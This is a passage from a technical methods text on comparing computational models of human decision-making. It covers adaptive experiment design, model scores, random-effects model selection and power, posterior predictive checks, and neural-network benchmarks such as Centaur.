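Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may adapt their strategy to how reliable the payouts are, which none of the three models allows. Misclassification could also explain part of the difference, because the ordinary designs recovered the true model much less often in simulations. A researcher could check this by applying the confusion matrix for the ordinary designs to the percentages from the optimised design. If the result is close to the percentages in the last column, misclassification could explain the difference without a change in strategy.

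A design is optimal only for the models and priors used in the search. A wrong set of models may do more harm in an adaptive design, because it also determines which questions come next. Participants may also notice that the experiment is responding to them and behave differently. If part of the session uses a fixed and varied set of choices, the researcher may see behaviour that none of the models predicted.

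In *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026) look for such behaviour. Their participants predicted the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones. The researchers fitted a neural network to people's predictions and searched for the kind of sequence on which the network would fall furthest short of an ideal learner. They tested 100 new people on that kind, refitted the network to all the data and repeated the search. The first search found sequences that almost always alternated, which people cannot predict well by tracking only which digit is more common. People did better than the network had predicted on every kind of sequence chosen this way.

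After five searches, the network predicted behaviour in unfamiliar tasks better than networks trained on randomly chosen tasks. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the other networks' unfamiliar tasks included those the search had chosen for their difficulty. However, the network also did better on two further sequences from outside both sets, even though it was trained on only six tasks and the network it was compared with was trained on nine. The method assumes that people adapt well to the task. If they are as bad at it as the current model, the search may reveal nothing new.

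### Response times

Response times can also separate models. If looking ahead takes time, the occasional planner should be slow on the trials when she looks ahead, and most of her decisions to wait should be slow. A discounter who does the same calculation on every trial should not show this pattern.

Hess and colleagues measured how much response times help in their learning task. People chose between two images whose chances of paying changed over time, and the payments encouraged fast answers. All seven candidate models described learning and choice in the same way, but in only four did response times depend on the learner's current beliefs, for instance on how uncertain the outcome was.

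The hardest parameter to recover describes how much people expect the pace of change itself to vary. Its recovery correlation was 0.30 to 0.54 in models that did not link beliefs to response times, and 0.67 to 0.81 in models that did. Without the link, response times carry no information about learning, so the lower correlations also show how well the parameter can be recovered from choices alone.

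Model comparison identified the true model in 66% of simulations on average, compared with at most about 19% for guessing among the seven models. Since all seven predicted similar choices, the comparison must have relied almost entirely on response times to tell them apart. This shows that the experiment could separate theories of response time, but not necessarily two theories of learning.

The study is also a worked example of what statisticians call a Bayesian workflow. Hess and colleagues wrote down the whole analysis in a time-stamped plan and then did the following:

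1. They set the priors from the pilot group's estimates, because priors affect which model wins and taking them from the main group would have used the same data twice.
2. They simulated 100 people from each model's priors to see whether the behaviour was plausible. They then used simulated people to test parameter and model recovery.
3. They fitted every model to the main group, starting each search from 400 points.
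4. They compared the four models that have the link with the three that do not, and then compared all seven individually. The models with the link best described an estimated 79% of participants.
5. They simulated new data from each person's fit and compared them with that person's accuracy and response times.

Hess and colleagues found that response times varied with people's uncertainty about the outcome, which supports the link. But using response times this way requires a correct formula for how beliefs affect speed. It also assumes that choices and response times are independent given a person's learning parameters, which the researchers list as a limitation. This assumption could fail if, for example, a tired participant is slow and careless on the same trials. The recovery tests simulated only people who satisfied both assumptions.

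### Records of what people look at

A researcher can also hide the rewards and record which ones people uncover. Suppose the later reward in the planning example is covered, and its amount changes from trial to trial so that people can't rely on memory. The discounter uncovers it every time, while the occasional planner does so on half the trials. If someone uncovers it on five trials in a row, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the discounter. A single choice made without uncovering it contradicts the claim that the person always looks ahead.

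In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated planners in Mouselab-MDP, a task of this type. Before choosing a path through a branching tree, the planner can reveal the reward at any point on the tree for a fee. Some planners looked one step ahead and others two or three, and all could remember only a limited number of rewards.

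Dubey and colleagues rated trees of different depths by how much they should reveal about the planner. No tree was best for every purpose. A tree can also be too small to distinguish between planners. If it ends after two steps, a planner who looks two steps ahead behaves identically to one who looks three steps ahead.

These records help only if people consider the rewards they uncover and ignore the rest. Someone may open a cover out of curiosity and ignore the number. Covers and fees may also change the behaviour under study, since a person who normally looks three steps ahead may stop at one when each look takes effort or incurs a fee. Recording eye movements leaves the rewards visible, but people may look at an option because they already prefer it, as in the studies of risky choice.

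### Changing one parameter at a time

Another method is to change the situation in a way that should affect only one parameter. For example, in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, people judged the size of disks from the feeling on the skin of their thumb and index finger and from the position of their hand. They might have averaged these two cues, giving more weight to the more reliable one, or used only the more reliable cue.

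In the first experiment, hand position was so much more reliable than the skin cues for most people that the two models made similar predictions. If two cues' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3, for example, the weighted average has an error of 0.95 and the better cue alone has an error of 1. If both standard deviations are 1, the average has an error of 0.71, which is much easier to distinguish from 1. The researchers therefore used smaller disks, which pressed more sharply into the skin and made the skin cues more reliable. The two models' predictions then differed significantly (p = 0.004).

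This method assumes that the change affects nothing else that matters. In the touch study, the researchers could partly check this assumption because they measured the reliability of the skin and position cues separately. In the planning example, a researcher might ask people to remember a string of digits, hoping that they will look ahead on a quarter of the trials instead of half. The occasional planner would then wait for the 20 with probability 0.34 instead of 0.56, and would still take 4 over 0 with probability 0.88. If remembering the digits also made her choices noisier and halved β, the probability of taking 4 over 0 would fall to 0.73. The researcher can therefore use this control item to check whether the digits affected more than planning.

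The researcher also has to specify how a manipulation changes the parameter. *dynConfiR*, a paper on software for modelling choices, response times and confidence, reports that some earlier studies assumed the internal signal grows as a power of the stimulus's physical strength. Researchers can instead fit a separate value for each strength, which avoids assuming a curve that may be wrong but makes the model more flexible and the test weaker.

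Knowing the exact curve matters less if the models predict different patterns rather than just effects of different sizes. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* compared three models of how people learn where to draw the line between two categories. It varied which stimuli appeared, how often they appeared and how often correct answers earned a reward, until the models predicted qualitatively different positions for the line.

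## Comparing the models on human data

After collecting people's choices, the researcher fits every candidate model to them and scores each fit, taking into account how many parameters the model has. Researchers use four main scores, which can give conflicting results even on very simple data.

### Four scores for the same 100 choices

Suppose someone chooses 100 times between two options whose values differ by 1, and picks the better one 60 times. A model in which the person chooses at random has no parameters, and its log-likelihood is 100 · ln 0.5, or −69.3. The softmax rule with β free has a log-likelihood of −67.3 at its best-fitting β, which is ln(60/40), or 0.41.

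| Score | Random choice | Softmax | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC (lower is better) | 138.6 | 136.6 | Softmax |
| BIC (lower is better) | 138.6 | 139.2 | Random choice |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation (higher is better) | −69.3 | −68.3 | Softmax |
| Log marginal likelihood, β from 0 to 2 (higher is better) | −69.3 | −68.7 | Softmax |
| Log marginal likelihood, β from 0 to 10 (higher is better) | −69.3 | −70.3 | Random choice |

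AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new choices by the same person. An unnecessary parameter fits some of the noise, which on average raises the log-likelihood of the fitted data by about half a point and lowers the log-likelihood of new data by about the same amount. AIC corrects for this gap by subtracting one point per parameter from the log-likelihood of the fitted data, then multiplies the result by −2.

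Leave-one-out cross-validation measures prediction directly. The researcher fits the model to 99 of the 100 choices, records the log probability it gives to the remaining one, repeats this for every choice and adds up the results. The total here is −68.3, the same as AIC divided by −2.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the model before any fitting. It averages the likelihood over the prior:

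p(y | m) = ∫ p(y | θ, m) · p(θ | m) dθ

Here y is the data, m is the model and θ is its parameters. A free parameter lowers this average if much of the prior covers values that fit badly. With a uniform prior on β from 0 to 2, the data favour the softmax rule by 1.9 to 1. If the prior extends to 10, they favour random choice by 2.7 to 1, and if it extends to 100, by 27 to 1. The best estimate of β is 0.41 with all three priors.

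BIC approximates −2 times the log marginal likelihood, and researchers can use it without stating a prior. The result still corresponds to a prior, however. In this example, BIC gives about the same answer as a prior from 0 to 5.

### How the prior enters the marginal likelihood

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, show that the marginal likelihood is itself a kind of cross-validation. Its logarithm is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each observation, using only the earlier ones:

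ln p(y | m) = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, m)

The first prediction uses no data, so it depends entirely on the prior, and the next few depend on it heavily. Fong and Holmes also prove that the same total comes from holding out every possible set of observations, averaging the scores for sets of each size, and adding the averages. A tenth of the terms in that sum come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

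They illustrate the danger with 100 points scattered around a sloping line. When the prior for the slope had a standard deviation of 1, the log marginal likelihood was −156.3 for the sloping line and −158.8 for a flat one, correctly favouring the sloping line. When the standard deviation was 100, the sloping line's score fell to −160.8, below the flat line's. They propose training each model on part of the data, such as 10% or 50%, and scoring only its predictions for the rest. With 10% for training, the sloping line scored higher under both priors.

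### Choosing a score

AIC and cross-validation suit a researcher who wants to predict a person's next choices, while the marginal likelihood suits one who wants to know which of several explicit hypotheses the data support. *Comparing the ability of the IAT and of the SC-IAT*, a study of tests for implicit attitudes, draws a similar distinction between AIC, which typically favours predictive accuracy, and BIC, which typically favours a simpler model meant to approximate the true one. It followed AIC where the two disagreed.

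That distinction does not settle the choice, because BIC can miss the true model when data are limited. In Robinson and colleagues' reanalysis of visual memory experiments, BIC almost never recovered the continuous model in any of the three designs they tested, and AIC recovered it reliably in only one. The MBB team's software guide, *Bayesian model selection for group studies*, concludes that no score can be assumed better in advance and that researchers should compare the scores with a confusion matrix for their own problem.

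If the scores still disagree on the human data, the researcher should report that. In the example with 60 choices out of 100, the disagreement mostly reflects weak evidence. With the same proportion in 400 choices, the softmax rule would lead by 8.1 points of log-likelihood, and both AIC and BIC would favour it.

### Holding out choices that depend on earlier ones

Cross-validation treats the held-out data as new, which, according to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), means they must be independent of the data used for fitting. Trials in a learning task are not independent, since the slot-machine player's choice on trial 50 depends on her payouts on the first 49.

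The model describes part of this dependence. To predict trial 50, the researcher has to run the learning rule through all 49 earlier trials, including any held-out ones, because skipping a payout would give a machine the wrong value. A held-out trial therefore stays in the sequence, but the researcher leaves its log probability out of the sum that the fitting maximises.

Trials can also resemble their neighbours for reasons the model leaves out, such as fatigue. Suppose the player concentrates at first and becomes careless later. A model with a separate β for every ten trials may predict randomly held-out trials well, because the trials around each one show how careless she was at the time. But it provides no β for trials after the last fitted group, so its success on the held-out trials is weak evidence that it would predict her future choices well.

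One remedy is to leave a gap between the test set and the data used for fitting. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) describes schemes that do this by dropping h observations on each side of the test set. With h = 5, the researcher predicts trial 50 from a fit that omits trials 45 to 55. The width of the gap is hard to choose because researchers typically do not know how far the dependence extends.

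Another scheme, leave-future-out cross-validation, predicts later data using only earlier data. The researcher fits the model to a warm-up period, predicts what comes next, adds those data to the fit and continues. The sum of the log predictive probabilities resembles the log marginal likelihood without its earliest terms. According to the 2009 survey, if the process that generates the data keeps changing, the only reasonable approach in general is to split the series once, fit the model to the first part and test it on the rest.

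Many choice experiments allow a simpler solution because they restart with new options. If a player learns about ten separate pairs of machines, the researcher can fit the model to the choices from nine pairs and predict all the choices for the tenth. Learned values don't carry over between pairs, although fatigue can.

### Why people should not be averaged first

Combining everyone's choices before fitting gives far more data, but the combined choices can break a rule that every person obeys.

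In the snack test, the softmax rule requires log odds to add. Everyone in a hypothetical group obeys this rule. Half have log odds of 2 for A over B and for B over C, and therefore 4 for A over C. The other half have no preferences, so all their log odds are 0.

| Choice | People with preferences | People without | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
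| A over C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

A pooled rate of 0.69 corresponds to log odds of 0.80. The softmax rule applied to the pooled data therefore predicts log odds of 1.60 for A over C, or a probability of 0.83. With 20 people and 100 choices per pair, the gap between 0.83 and 0.74 is more than six standard errors, so the researcher would confidently reject the softmax rule even though every participant followed it.

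A single person who guesses on half the trials and otherwise has log odds of 2 and 4 would also produce exactly the pooled rates. More pooled data would not distinguish that person from the mixed group, but looking at each individual's data easily would.

Averaging across people can also make discounting look hyperbolic when everyone discounts exponentially. Suppose half the people have γ = 0.99 per day and half have γ = 0.90. On average, a reward keeps 63% of its value after 10 days and 27% after 60. An exponential curve that matches the 10-day figure predicts 6% after 60 days, while a hyperbolic curve that matches it predicts 22%, so the hyperbolic curve fits the average much better.

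Researchers can avoid both errors by fitting each person separately, as Collins did for the models of memory and habit, but the individual estimates will be noisier. Hierarchical methods reduce this noise by also estimating how the parameters vary across the group, which pulls uncertain estimates towards typical values. But this works properly only if everyone in the group follows the same model. Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate people's parameters and compare the models at the same time in *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*.

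### One model for everyone, or several

After separate fits, each person has a score for each model. Fixed-effects selection assumes that one model describes everyone, though people may differ in their parameters. It adds up the differences in log marginal likelihood:

ln GBF = Σₙ [ln p(yₙ | A) − ln p(yₙ | B)]

GBF stands for group Bayes factor, and yₙ is the data from person n. Suppose that the data from 19 of 20 people favour model A by 1 log unit each, and the last person's data favour model B by 40. The sum is 19 − 40 = −21, so fixed-effects selection favours B by more than a billion to one. This is correct if everyone follows the same model, because the last person's data are far less likely under A than under B. The problem is that assumption, since the last person may have used a different strategy or misunderstood the instructions.

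Stephan, Penny and colleagues, in *Bayesian model selection for group studies*, introduced a random-effects method that lets different people follow different models and estimates how common each model is. Rosa, Bestmann and colleagues (2010), in *Bayesian model selection maps for group studies*, set out its steps:

1. Start as if each model had already described one person.
2. For each person, combine the evidence from their data with the current estimate of how common each model is. This gives the probability that each model generated their data.
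3. Add these probabilities over people to get the expected number who follow each model.
4. Update the estimate of how common the models are, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In the example, a lead of 1 log unit gives A a probability of 0.73 for each of the 19 people if both models are equally common. That probability rises as the estimated share of people described by A increases. The last person counts as one follower of B. In the exact calculation, the estimated share for A is about 86%.

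The result would be the same even if the last person favoured B by 400. *Formal Comparison of Dual-Parameter Temporal Discounting Models in Controls and Pathological Gamblers* explains that the probability that a model generated someone's data cannot exceed 1, which limits any one person's influence.

Rosa and colleagues found a real case of this kind in brain scans of 12 people who responded to targets on a screen. They compared two models of brain activity, only one of which included an effect of whether a cue had correctly indicated the target's side. At some points in the brain, nearly everyone's data favoured the model without this effect, but one person's data strongly favoured the other. There, fixed-effects selection chose the model with the effect, and random-effects selection chose the one without it.

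Researchers often use BIC in place of the marginal likelihood here. They then need to enter −BIC/2, because the method takes a log probability, for which higher is better. Entering BIC itself would make the worst model rank first.

### Exceedance probability

In symbols, the exceedance probability of model k (how likely it is to be the most common candidate) is

EPₖ = P(rₖ > rⱼ for every other model j | data)

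Here rₖ is the share of the population that follows model k. In the 20-person example, the exceedance probability of A is 0.996. A model can have an exceedance probability this high without describing nearly everyone, so researchers need to report the estimated share as well.

Exceedance probability also takes for granted that the models differ in how common they are. The protected version allows for the possibility that they are all equally common and that the observed differences arose by chance:

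PEPₖ = (1 − BOR) · EPₖ + BOR / K

K is the number of candidate models. BOR, the Bayesian omnibus risk, is the probability that all of them are equally common. In the example, BOR is about 0.06 and the protected exceedance probability of A is 0.97.

The correction matters more when the result is closer. Suppose the researcher knows for certain that 14 of 20 people follow A and 6 follow B. The exceedance probability of A is 0.96, but BOR is 0.44, so the protected exceedance probability is only 0.76.

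An exceedance probability of 0.95 is a common threshold for strong evidence. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* uses this threshold for the protected exceedance probability, but also counts any value above chance (1/K for K models) as some support. That seems too generous, because with five candidates a model could count as supported at 0.25, when the probability that some other model is the most common is 0.75.

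The two-environment tests of a reward function depend on people using the same model in both environments, but analysing each condition separately is not enough to show that they do. If model A describes 15 of 20 people in each condition, as many as 10 people could have switched models between conditions. The MBB team's method treats each combination of models across the conditions as a candidate (A in both, A then B, and so on) and adds up each person's log evidence for it across the conditions. It then compares the combinations in which the model stays the same with those in which it changes.

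### How many people are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference that exists. In 2025, Payam Piray proposed a framework for calculating the power of model comparisons, mainly for random-effects selection, and concluded that roughly 60% to 80% of computational modelling studies have too little power. Piray also warned that many studies use fixed-effects selection, which can have a very high false positive rate.

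For example, suppose half the population follows A, half follows B, and each person's data favour their own model by 3 log units. In a sample of 20, even an 11 to 9 split gives a total lead of 6 log units, or odds of 400 to 1. Fixed-effects selection therefore produces strong evidence for one model unless the split is exactly 10 to 10. This happens in 82% of studies with 20 people and 92% of studies with 100, although the two models are equally common in the population.

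The power of random-effects selection depends heavily on how common the leading model really is. The next table assumes two models, 20 people and no error in identifying which model each person follows. At least 14 of the 20 must follow the leading model for its exceedance probability to be above 0.95, and at least 16 for its protected exceedance probability to be above 0.95.

| True share who follow A | Exceedance probability of A above 0.95 | Protected version above 0.95 |
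|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 5% |
| 70% | 61% | 24% |
| 80% | 91% | 63% |
| 90% | over 99% | 96% |

If the true share is 50%, one model or the other still passes the first threshold in 12% of studies, but passes the second in only 1%. A study needs about 155 people for an 80% chance of passing the first threshold if the true share is 60%, but fewer than 40 if it is 70%.

*Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, one of two commentaries published in 2026, makes this dependence its main point. It argues that Piray gave too little attention to how large a share to expect, and that the figure of 60% to 80% therefore does not follow from the analysis. It does not claim that the studies had enough power, and it welcomes Piray's demonstration of the problems with fixed-effects selection and a new method for controlling false positives.

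The second commentary, *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection*, argues that the simulations are unrealistic because they are too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others. It raises similar doubts about the simulations of fixed-effects selection.

The objection to the overall figure is convincing, since the same 20-person study can have a power of 25% or over 99%. But it does not justify fixed-effects selection for groups in which people may follow different models. The method's error rate depends on the simulation, but one person can reverse its result in any group where the others' leads are small. Researchers planning a study can calculate power for several plausible shares and account for the errors in classifying individuals that they found in their own model recovery test.

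### Adding candidate models

Adding candidate models also reduces power. Suppose the true model leads every rival by 3 log units in one person's data, and all the models have equal prior probabilities. Its posterior probability is then 95% with one rival, 83% with four and 69% with nine. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) calls this model dilution. Researchers must choose between excluding models that may matter and accepting results that are too cautious.

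In a group, the effect also depends on which models the researcher adds, even when the data stay the same. If 12 of 20 people follow A and 8 follow B, the exceedance probability of A is 0.81. If the researcher replaces A with two slightly different versions that describe 6 people each, B has the most followers. Splitting B into two versions with 4 people each would instead raise the exceedance probability of A to about 0.95.

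Researchers can avoid this by comparing families of models that share a feature. *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, a study of how people judge their direction of movement, added up the estimated number of participants using each model with the same component. In a test of IRL assumptions, one family could contain every model with exponential discounting and another every model with hyperbolic discounting, whatever the models assume about noise. Each family should have the same total prior probability, because otherwise the family with more models starts with an advantage.

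## When a worse-fitting assumption counts as falsified

AIC, BIC and the other scores rank the candidate models, and one model comes first even if none of them describes people well. A model can also score worse than a rival even though its assumption can produce what people did. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin propose rejecting a model when it can't produce the behavior. The researcher simulates the model with its best-fitting parameters and checks whether a particular pattern in the human data also appears in the simulated choices. If it doesn't, the researcher rejects the model, whatever its score.

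### A better fit without the behaviour

Palminteri and colleagues' main example is a task with two symbols, one paying 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 15 trials, the symbols swap payout rates without warning. They generated choices from a simulated learner and fitted two very simple models to them, win-stay-lose-shift (described earlier) and a repetition model that ignores payouts and repeats the last choice with a fixed probability. The repetition model fitted better, but its simulated choices followed the rewards neither before nor after the swap.

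A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a person repeats the previous choice on 85% of 100 trials and follows win-stay-lose-shift on 70%. Fitting each model to these choices and then simulating it gives:

| Model | Log-likelihood | Simulated players choosing symbol 1 before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −42 | 50% | 50% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −61 | 62% | 38% |

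The repetition model leads by 19 points because people's successive choices resemble each other. Palminteri and colleagues compare it to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is often right but doesn't explain the weather.

A model can pass one such test and still be wrong. In a second comparison, a standard reward learner reproduced the reversal, but a model that followed a weighted average of recent choices did not. The second model still scored better because successive choices depended on each other more than the standard learner could explain. Both models were wrong, since each failed to reproduce one of the two patterns.

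### A model that performs too well

A simulation can also fail by being too good at the task. In an example from *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a player sees one of three pictures and presses one of three keys. The first key is correct for two of the pictures, the second for the other picture, and the third is always wrong. Wilson and Collins simulated a "blind" player, who learns how often each key is correct but ignores the pictures, and a second player, who learns a separate value for each key with each picture.

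They then fitted the picture-based model to both players. It gave the blind player's choices a higher average probability than those of the player who used the pictures, because the blind player was less noisy. A researcher looking only at this average might conclude that the blind player uses the pictures.

Simulating the fitted model shows the mistake. If the pictures are equally common, a blind player can be right at most two thirds of the time in the long run, by always pressing the first key. In simulation, the picture-based model learned to do clearly better than the blind player whose choices it was fitted to.

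### Posterior predictive checks

Statisticians call this kind of test a posterior predictive check. In its Bayesian form, it has four steps:

1. Fit the model, and draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate the whole experiment with those values, using the same number of people and trials.
3. Calculate the chosen statistic, T, in the simulated data exactly as in the human data.
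4. Repeat many times, and see how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the human one.

For a statistic that is unusually high in the human data, the last step estimates

p = P(T(simulated data) ≥ T(human data) | human data)

Suppose that ten trials after a swap, only 10 of 40 people still choose the symbol that used to be better. The repetition model predicts about 20. It would produce 10 or fewer in about 0.1% of experiments, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

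Palminteri and colleagues say a model should be rejected only if the pattern is undetectable in the simulated data and the simulated and human data differ significantly. The second requirement matters because a pattern that the model does produce can go undetected in a small simulated sample.

Some statistics make the check too easy to pass. A model with a free parameter for side bias will nearly always reproduce the share of left-hand choices, because fitting adjusts that parameter to match it. The check should use a statistic that no parameter was directly adjusted to match, such as how quickly people switch after a swap.

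### Free simulation and one-step prediction

Researchers sometimes replace free simulation with one-step prediction, in which the model predicts each choice from the person's own earlier choices and payouts. In a free simulation, the earlier choices and payouts are simulated too.

The repetition model shows why this difference matters. If a person switches to the second symbol on trial 19, the model's one-step prediction for trial 20 is that they will probably choose the second symbol again. Plotted over the session, the predictions reverse one trial after the person does, so the model seems to reproduce the reversal even though each prediction only copies the person's previous choice from the data.

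One-step predictions are still useful for finding the trials on which a model goes wrong. In free simulation, by contrast, an unlucky early loss can lead a simulated player to a series of choices that the real person never made. Researchers should therefore compare distributions over many simulated players rather than one simulated player with one person.

### Choosing the pattern first

Almost any model will fail on some statistic if the researcher tries enough statistics, so the researcher has to choose the pattern to test before collecting the data. Palminteri and colleagues recommend designing the task around at least one pattern that some candidate models produce and others don't in simulations over a wide range of parameters. After the experiment, the researcher first checks that the pattern exists in the human data. Wilson and Collins report that modelling is rarely informative when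 a simple analysis shows no sign of the expected effect.

Palminteri and colleagues allow an exception when nobody knows which pattern to look for, as with the question of whether people learn more from good news than from bad. They suggest that good recovery and better prediction of held-out data can then be enough. This looks too lenient after the later dispute over repetition, described above, because good recovery of the learning rates did not rule out a false bias.

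### How much predictable behaviour a model misses

A posterior predictive check covers only the patterns that someone thought to test, so it does not show how much predictable behaviour the model misses in total. The average probability that the model gives to people's choices does not show this either, because choices are partly random and nobody knows the highest average that any model could reach.

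A flexible predictor gives a rough answer. The researcher trains a neural network on the same kind of choices and tests both the network and the model on held-out data. If both receive the same information, neither can on average beat the process that produced the choices. The network's lead in log-likelihood per choice is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model misses, apart from sampling error:

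L(network) − L(model) ≤ average D between the true process and the model

Here L is the average log probability of the held-out choices, and D is the divergence used earlier to measure evidence per choice. A network that has not learned everything makes the gap look too small. If the network receives extra information, the gap also includes the improvement in prediction due to that information.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used recurrent networks small enough to interpret. These networks carry a few numbers forward from trial to trial, as a reward learner carries forward its learned values. Networks with one to four such numbers predicted animals' choices better than over 30 established models. In three human tasks with about 900 to 2,000 people each, networks with 5 to 20 numbers predicted choices best, and those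 with two to four predicted them better than every cognitive model that carried forward as many numbers.

They also trained networks on simulated reward learners and Bayesian learners. On this simulated data, the networks matched the true model but did not beat it, so a clear lead on real data suggests that the established models are missing something. However, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the simpler models. In one mouse, training a large network on many animals and then using it to train a small network cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350.

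### When the gap leaves the conclusion standing

A model can fail to capture much of people's behavior and still be right about the question being tested. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined a task in which people see four payouts from two slot machines and then make either one free choice or six. The first free choice is noisier when five more will follow. Researchers had interpreted the extra noise as deliberate random exploration, but it might have been a regularity that their simple model could not represent.

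With data from 1,392 people, networks raised pseudo-R², the proportional improvement over random guessing in log-likelihood, from 0.217 to between 0.312 and 0.385. By this measure the simple model captured at most 56% of what the best network did. If the extra noise had been hidden structure, the networks should have helped most with the six-choice games. They didn't:

| Predictor | Correct, one free choice | Correct, six free choices |
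|---|---|---|
| Simple model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks told who was choosing | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Simple model, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks not told who was choosing | 81.1% | 73.1% |

The difference between the two kinds of game stayed at about six percentage points for the predictors that took account of individuals, and it was also present in the first game people played. The simple model is incomplete, but its claim that people become more random still holds. Networks without information about who was choosing were hardly more accurate than the simple model, so much of the structure it misses probably concerns differences between people. "Random" here means unpredictable from the networks' inputs, which did not include what people were thinking.

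### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious benchmark is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took a large language model and trained it further on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. For people whose data were not used in training, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.56 for established cognitive models. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 57% for the choice a person made. The cognitive models used one set of parameters for everyone, which probably exaggerates the gap, since researchers normally fit them to individuals.

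Binz and colleagues also ran free simulations of the slot-machine task just described, in which simulated players earned about as much as people and sought information to a similar degree. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, simulated the same task but measured how often players chose the better machine. Their simulated players did not show the difference between short and long games that people show, and did not improve within a long game as people do. These results can both be true because they concern different statistics, which is a good reason to agree on the statistic beforehand.

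Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a reversal task in which the payouts swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the original language model did, but when it generated choices itself, its simulated players reversed only weakly, and some never switched. The comparison data came from a reward-learning model, not from people, but players who stay with a machine after it stops paying still don't behave like most humans.

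Another criticism concerns what Centaur uses to make its predictions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models in all four tasks. When given only the list of past choices, it did so in two. Its predictions got worse each time, so it was using some of the removed text.

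Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then masked the content of the stimuli and feedback. Masking removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and lowered their scores to below chance. This is hard to explain if the models used only past choices. But scores below chance also suggest that the masked text confused the models, so the 75.7% may overstate how much they relied on the content.

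A benchmark can reasonably rely on people's past choices. If people repeat themselves, a model without repetition misses that predictable behaviour. The researcher goes wrong by treating the whole gap in fit between the benchmark and the model as evidence about how people weigh rewards. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms and so models behaviour without cognition. This is a fair objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but not to using it as a benchmark, which doesn't need a mechanism.

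A model used to estimate the ceiling does need to be accurate on the task at hand. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models had nearly equal scores on familiar experiments, between 0.509 and 0.537, so they all appeared close to a ceiling. On 18 new experiments, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Oh and Gobet conclude that such a model gives a trustworthy ceiling only for the kinds of experiment in its training data. A researcher testing IRL assumptions on a new task would have to train a network on that task or accept a much less certain estimate.

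In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) have since applied free simulation to dozens of experiments at once. Their model, CORE, combines a few established principles of memory and learning. It predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies and, when simulated, reproduced 50 of 67 published effects.

The list of all 17 failures is more useful than the total. One is a failure to reproduce the sign of planning in a version of the two-step task. In six others, the effect went in the right direction but did not reach significance. Resampling the human participants reproduced some of those six effects only 65% to 85% of the time, so these failures are weak evidence against the model.

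### From a gap to a particular mistake

A network may predict people's choices better than Boltzmann rationality does because people discount hyperbolically, but also because they repeat earlier choices, get tired or prefer the left-hand button. The size of the gap in accuracy doesn't distinguish between these causes, so the researcher has to look at the choices that the network predicts and the Boltzmann model doesn't.

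Binz and colleagues studied a task in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They tested a rule generated by a language model, that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule had an AIC of 181.7, against 72.5 for Centaur. In the choices that only Centaur predicted well, people took the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the AIC fell to 71.7.

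Ji-An and colleagues found a missing process by examining how their networks' internal values changed. After a monkey made an unrewarded choice, the value of that option drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero as in the usual models of forgetting. Adding this drift to an ordinary reward learner made it predict almost as well as the network. In both studies, the repaired model is better evidence than the original gap in accuracy because it shows which assumption was making the predictions less accurate.

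### Blaming another assumption

Even a clear failure in simulation shows only that at least one of several combined assumptions is wrong. Exponential discounting predicts nothing until the researcher adds a noise rule and an assumption about what the person believes, so a defender can always say that one of these additions was wrong. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem-Quine problem. Palminteri and colleagues therefore go a little too far in calling the rejection of a model definitive.

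Blaming the auxiliary assumptions for a failed prediction is less plausible when the researcher has checked them well. Suppose the tested assumption has a 60% probability beforehand, and the observed result is impossible if both it and the auxiliary assumptions hold, but equally likely in every other case. The result then lowers the probability of the tested assumption to 13% if the auxiliary assumptions had a 90% probability beforehand, but only to 38% if they had a 60% probability.

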